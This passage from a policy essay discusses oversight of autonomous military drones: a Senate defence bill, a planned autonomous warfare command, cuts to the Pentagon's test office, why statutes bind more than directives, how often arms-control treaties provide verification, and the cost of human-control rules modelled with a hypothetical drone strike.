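The Senate committee's draft would give the test office new duties on autonomous weapons and also create another tester. It would set up a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for joint training, doctrine and operational employment, the Arms Control Association reports. The command's head would also be the main operational test authority for such systems and could buy limited numbers of prototypes under contracts of up to $20 million, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

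Letting the services that use drones test them has some merit. Each American service already has its own operational test organisation, and a commander whose troops depend on a drone has good reason to find out whether it flies in rain or under jamming. Commanders have less interest in testing safeguards that slow the drone down. A commander under pressure to field thousands of drones may be glad to learn that the stop command works, but less eager to learn that operators need 60 seconds per target when the plan allows ten. The usual remedy is to have an outside office check the services' tests, but the department wants to shrink that office.

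Hegseth has his own plan for a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. As of early December it was still a project. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with these deadlines:

- by 31 December 2026, confer with Congress on the command's authorities
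- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability

Creating such a command requires a statute. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill's passage was in doubt in October.

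The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems quickly, and mentions neither testing nor human oversight. The memo as reported does not establish whether this command would take over the test authority in the Senate's draft. If it did, the officer responsible for multiplying the number of drones would also judge whether they were ready.

### Why a statute binds more than a directive

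The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 to govern its own conduct. Its leaders can waive the senior review in an urgent case, and they can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. If an officer breaches it, the department may prefer to change the rule rather than punish the breach. Changing the rule would be much harder if it were a statute, because the department's leaders would have to persuade both chambers of Congress and the president, or enough members to override a veto.

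The cuts to the test office show how statute can protect oversight. Hegseth told the office to eliminate functions that no statute required, but the office itself survived because only Congress can abolish it. Its oversight of weapons on the faster buying route was more exposed, and GAO has raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require that oversight. The Senate draft would write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into statute, which would make the review harder to cut.

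A statute can still fail if its wording is loose or nobody enforces it. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request a "sufficient" budget for the test office, and a few months later the department requested a third of the previous amount. The lawmakers say the department is not meeting the requirement. The department can reply that the amount is sufficient for a smaller office, much as it can defend almost any level of human judgement as "appropriate". A minimum figure in the law would have made that reply harder to defend.

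The same lawmakers complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. They cited a law that entitles Congress to an unclassified version, and asked for an explanation by 26 August. The U.S. House of Representatives' final text of the defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Congress thus had to return to a subject it had already legislated on, but it did not need the department's consent to do so.

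### How often do treaties provide for inspection?

Between states there is no common legislature to return to, and often nobody to make a finding in the first place. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted how often arms control agreements provide for any check. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and sorted 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight:

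| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves, and nobody verifies the reports |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, without a binding procedure |
| None | The agreement provides no oversight |

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40%, had no oversight. Independent inspection has also become rarer in new agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which has no successor.

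The team did the study at a two-day research event in April 2026 and published it as a short blog post. Despite the title, the agreements date from 1817 to 2021, so some are far older than modern inspection. The count gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a count of agreements can't support the heading's claim that 40% of "all regulated weapons" lack oversight. The post also places the SALT agreements of the 1970s in an era of independent inspection, although the two sides checked compliance mainly with their own satellites.

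The decline in new agreements is nonetheless striking, but the nuclear and chemical inspectorates set up earlier still work, so inspections have not declined. The count also doesn't measure whether states kept their promises. If an agreement has no inspectors, states may all be ignoring it, or none may have wanted to break it.

### Do rules without inspection change anything?

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. If these bans work without inspectors, a rule on human oversight might too.

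Armies lose little by giving up the three banned weapons, because ordinary bullets and shells are enough, and a breach leaves evidence in the victims that an enemy's doctors can find without anyone's permission. Neither is true of drone attacks without human control. A drone that selects its own targets can be very useful when jamming cuts off piloted ones, and the wound looks the same whether a person or the drone chose the target.

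The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match. It too has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Wan and colleagues see the same danger for military AI, since developers can use civilian hardware and adapt a surveillance model for targeting. Gubrud and Altmann also call for strong compliance measures rather than relying on the example of the three successful bans, because a ban on autonomous weapons would be easy to break and breaking it may bring an advantage.

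The ban on cluster munitions shows that a rule can influence states that never accepted it. A group of governments negotiated the ban outside the Geneva talks, which require consensus, and 111 states joined, by Wan and colleagues' count. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban still damages the reputations of states that use them. Procurement provides better evidence of the ban's influence. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop production, citing falling orders and political difficulty in getting sales approved.

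The opposing argument is that restraint by one side gives the other an advantage, and that a neighbour's poor reputation is little comfort to a country that expects to be invaded. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, arguing that it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which was not bound by the ban.

How much an oversight rule weakens the side that follows it depends on the rule. Suppose a brigade launches 100 attack drones and jamming cuts the link to 40 of them in the last kilometre. 70% of the 60 drones that keep their link hit their target. If onboard software is allowed to finish the attack, half of the other 40 also hit.

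| Rule | Hits |
|---|---|
| An operator must be able to stop the drone until impact | 42 |
| An operator must mark the target before the link fails, and software may finish | 62 |
| As above, and the unit must also keep the approval and the image of the marked target | 62 |

The brigade makes about a third fewer hits under the strictest rule, and an enemy that ignored it would have a real advantage. Keeping the approval and the image takes some storage and a few seconds of work. These records are useful to a force even if its enemy keeps none, because it can find out which software misidentifies a tractor as a rocket launcher, or which crew nearly hit its own side.

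The objection to one-sided restraint is therefore strong against a rule requiring control until impact, but weak against most of what an auditor needs. Wan and colleagues want willing states to copy the process that produced the cluster munitions ban, with a shared goal, a two-year deadline, decisions by vote instead of consensus, and participation by civil society groups. Such a coalition could begin with rules on approvals, records and retention periods, which its members could accept even if Russia and the United States stayed out. Members that export drones could put the same duties into their sales contracts to reach some buyers that had not joined.
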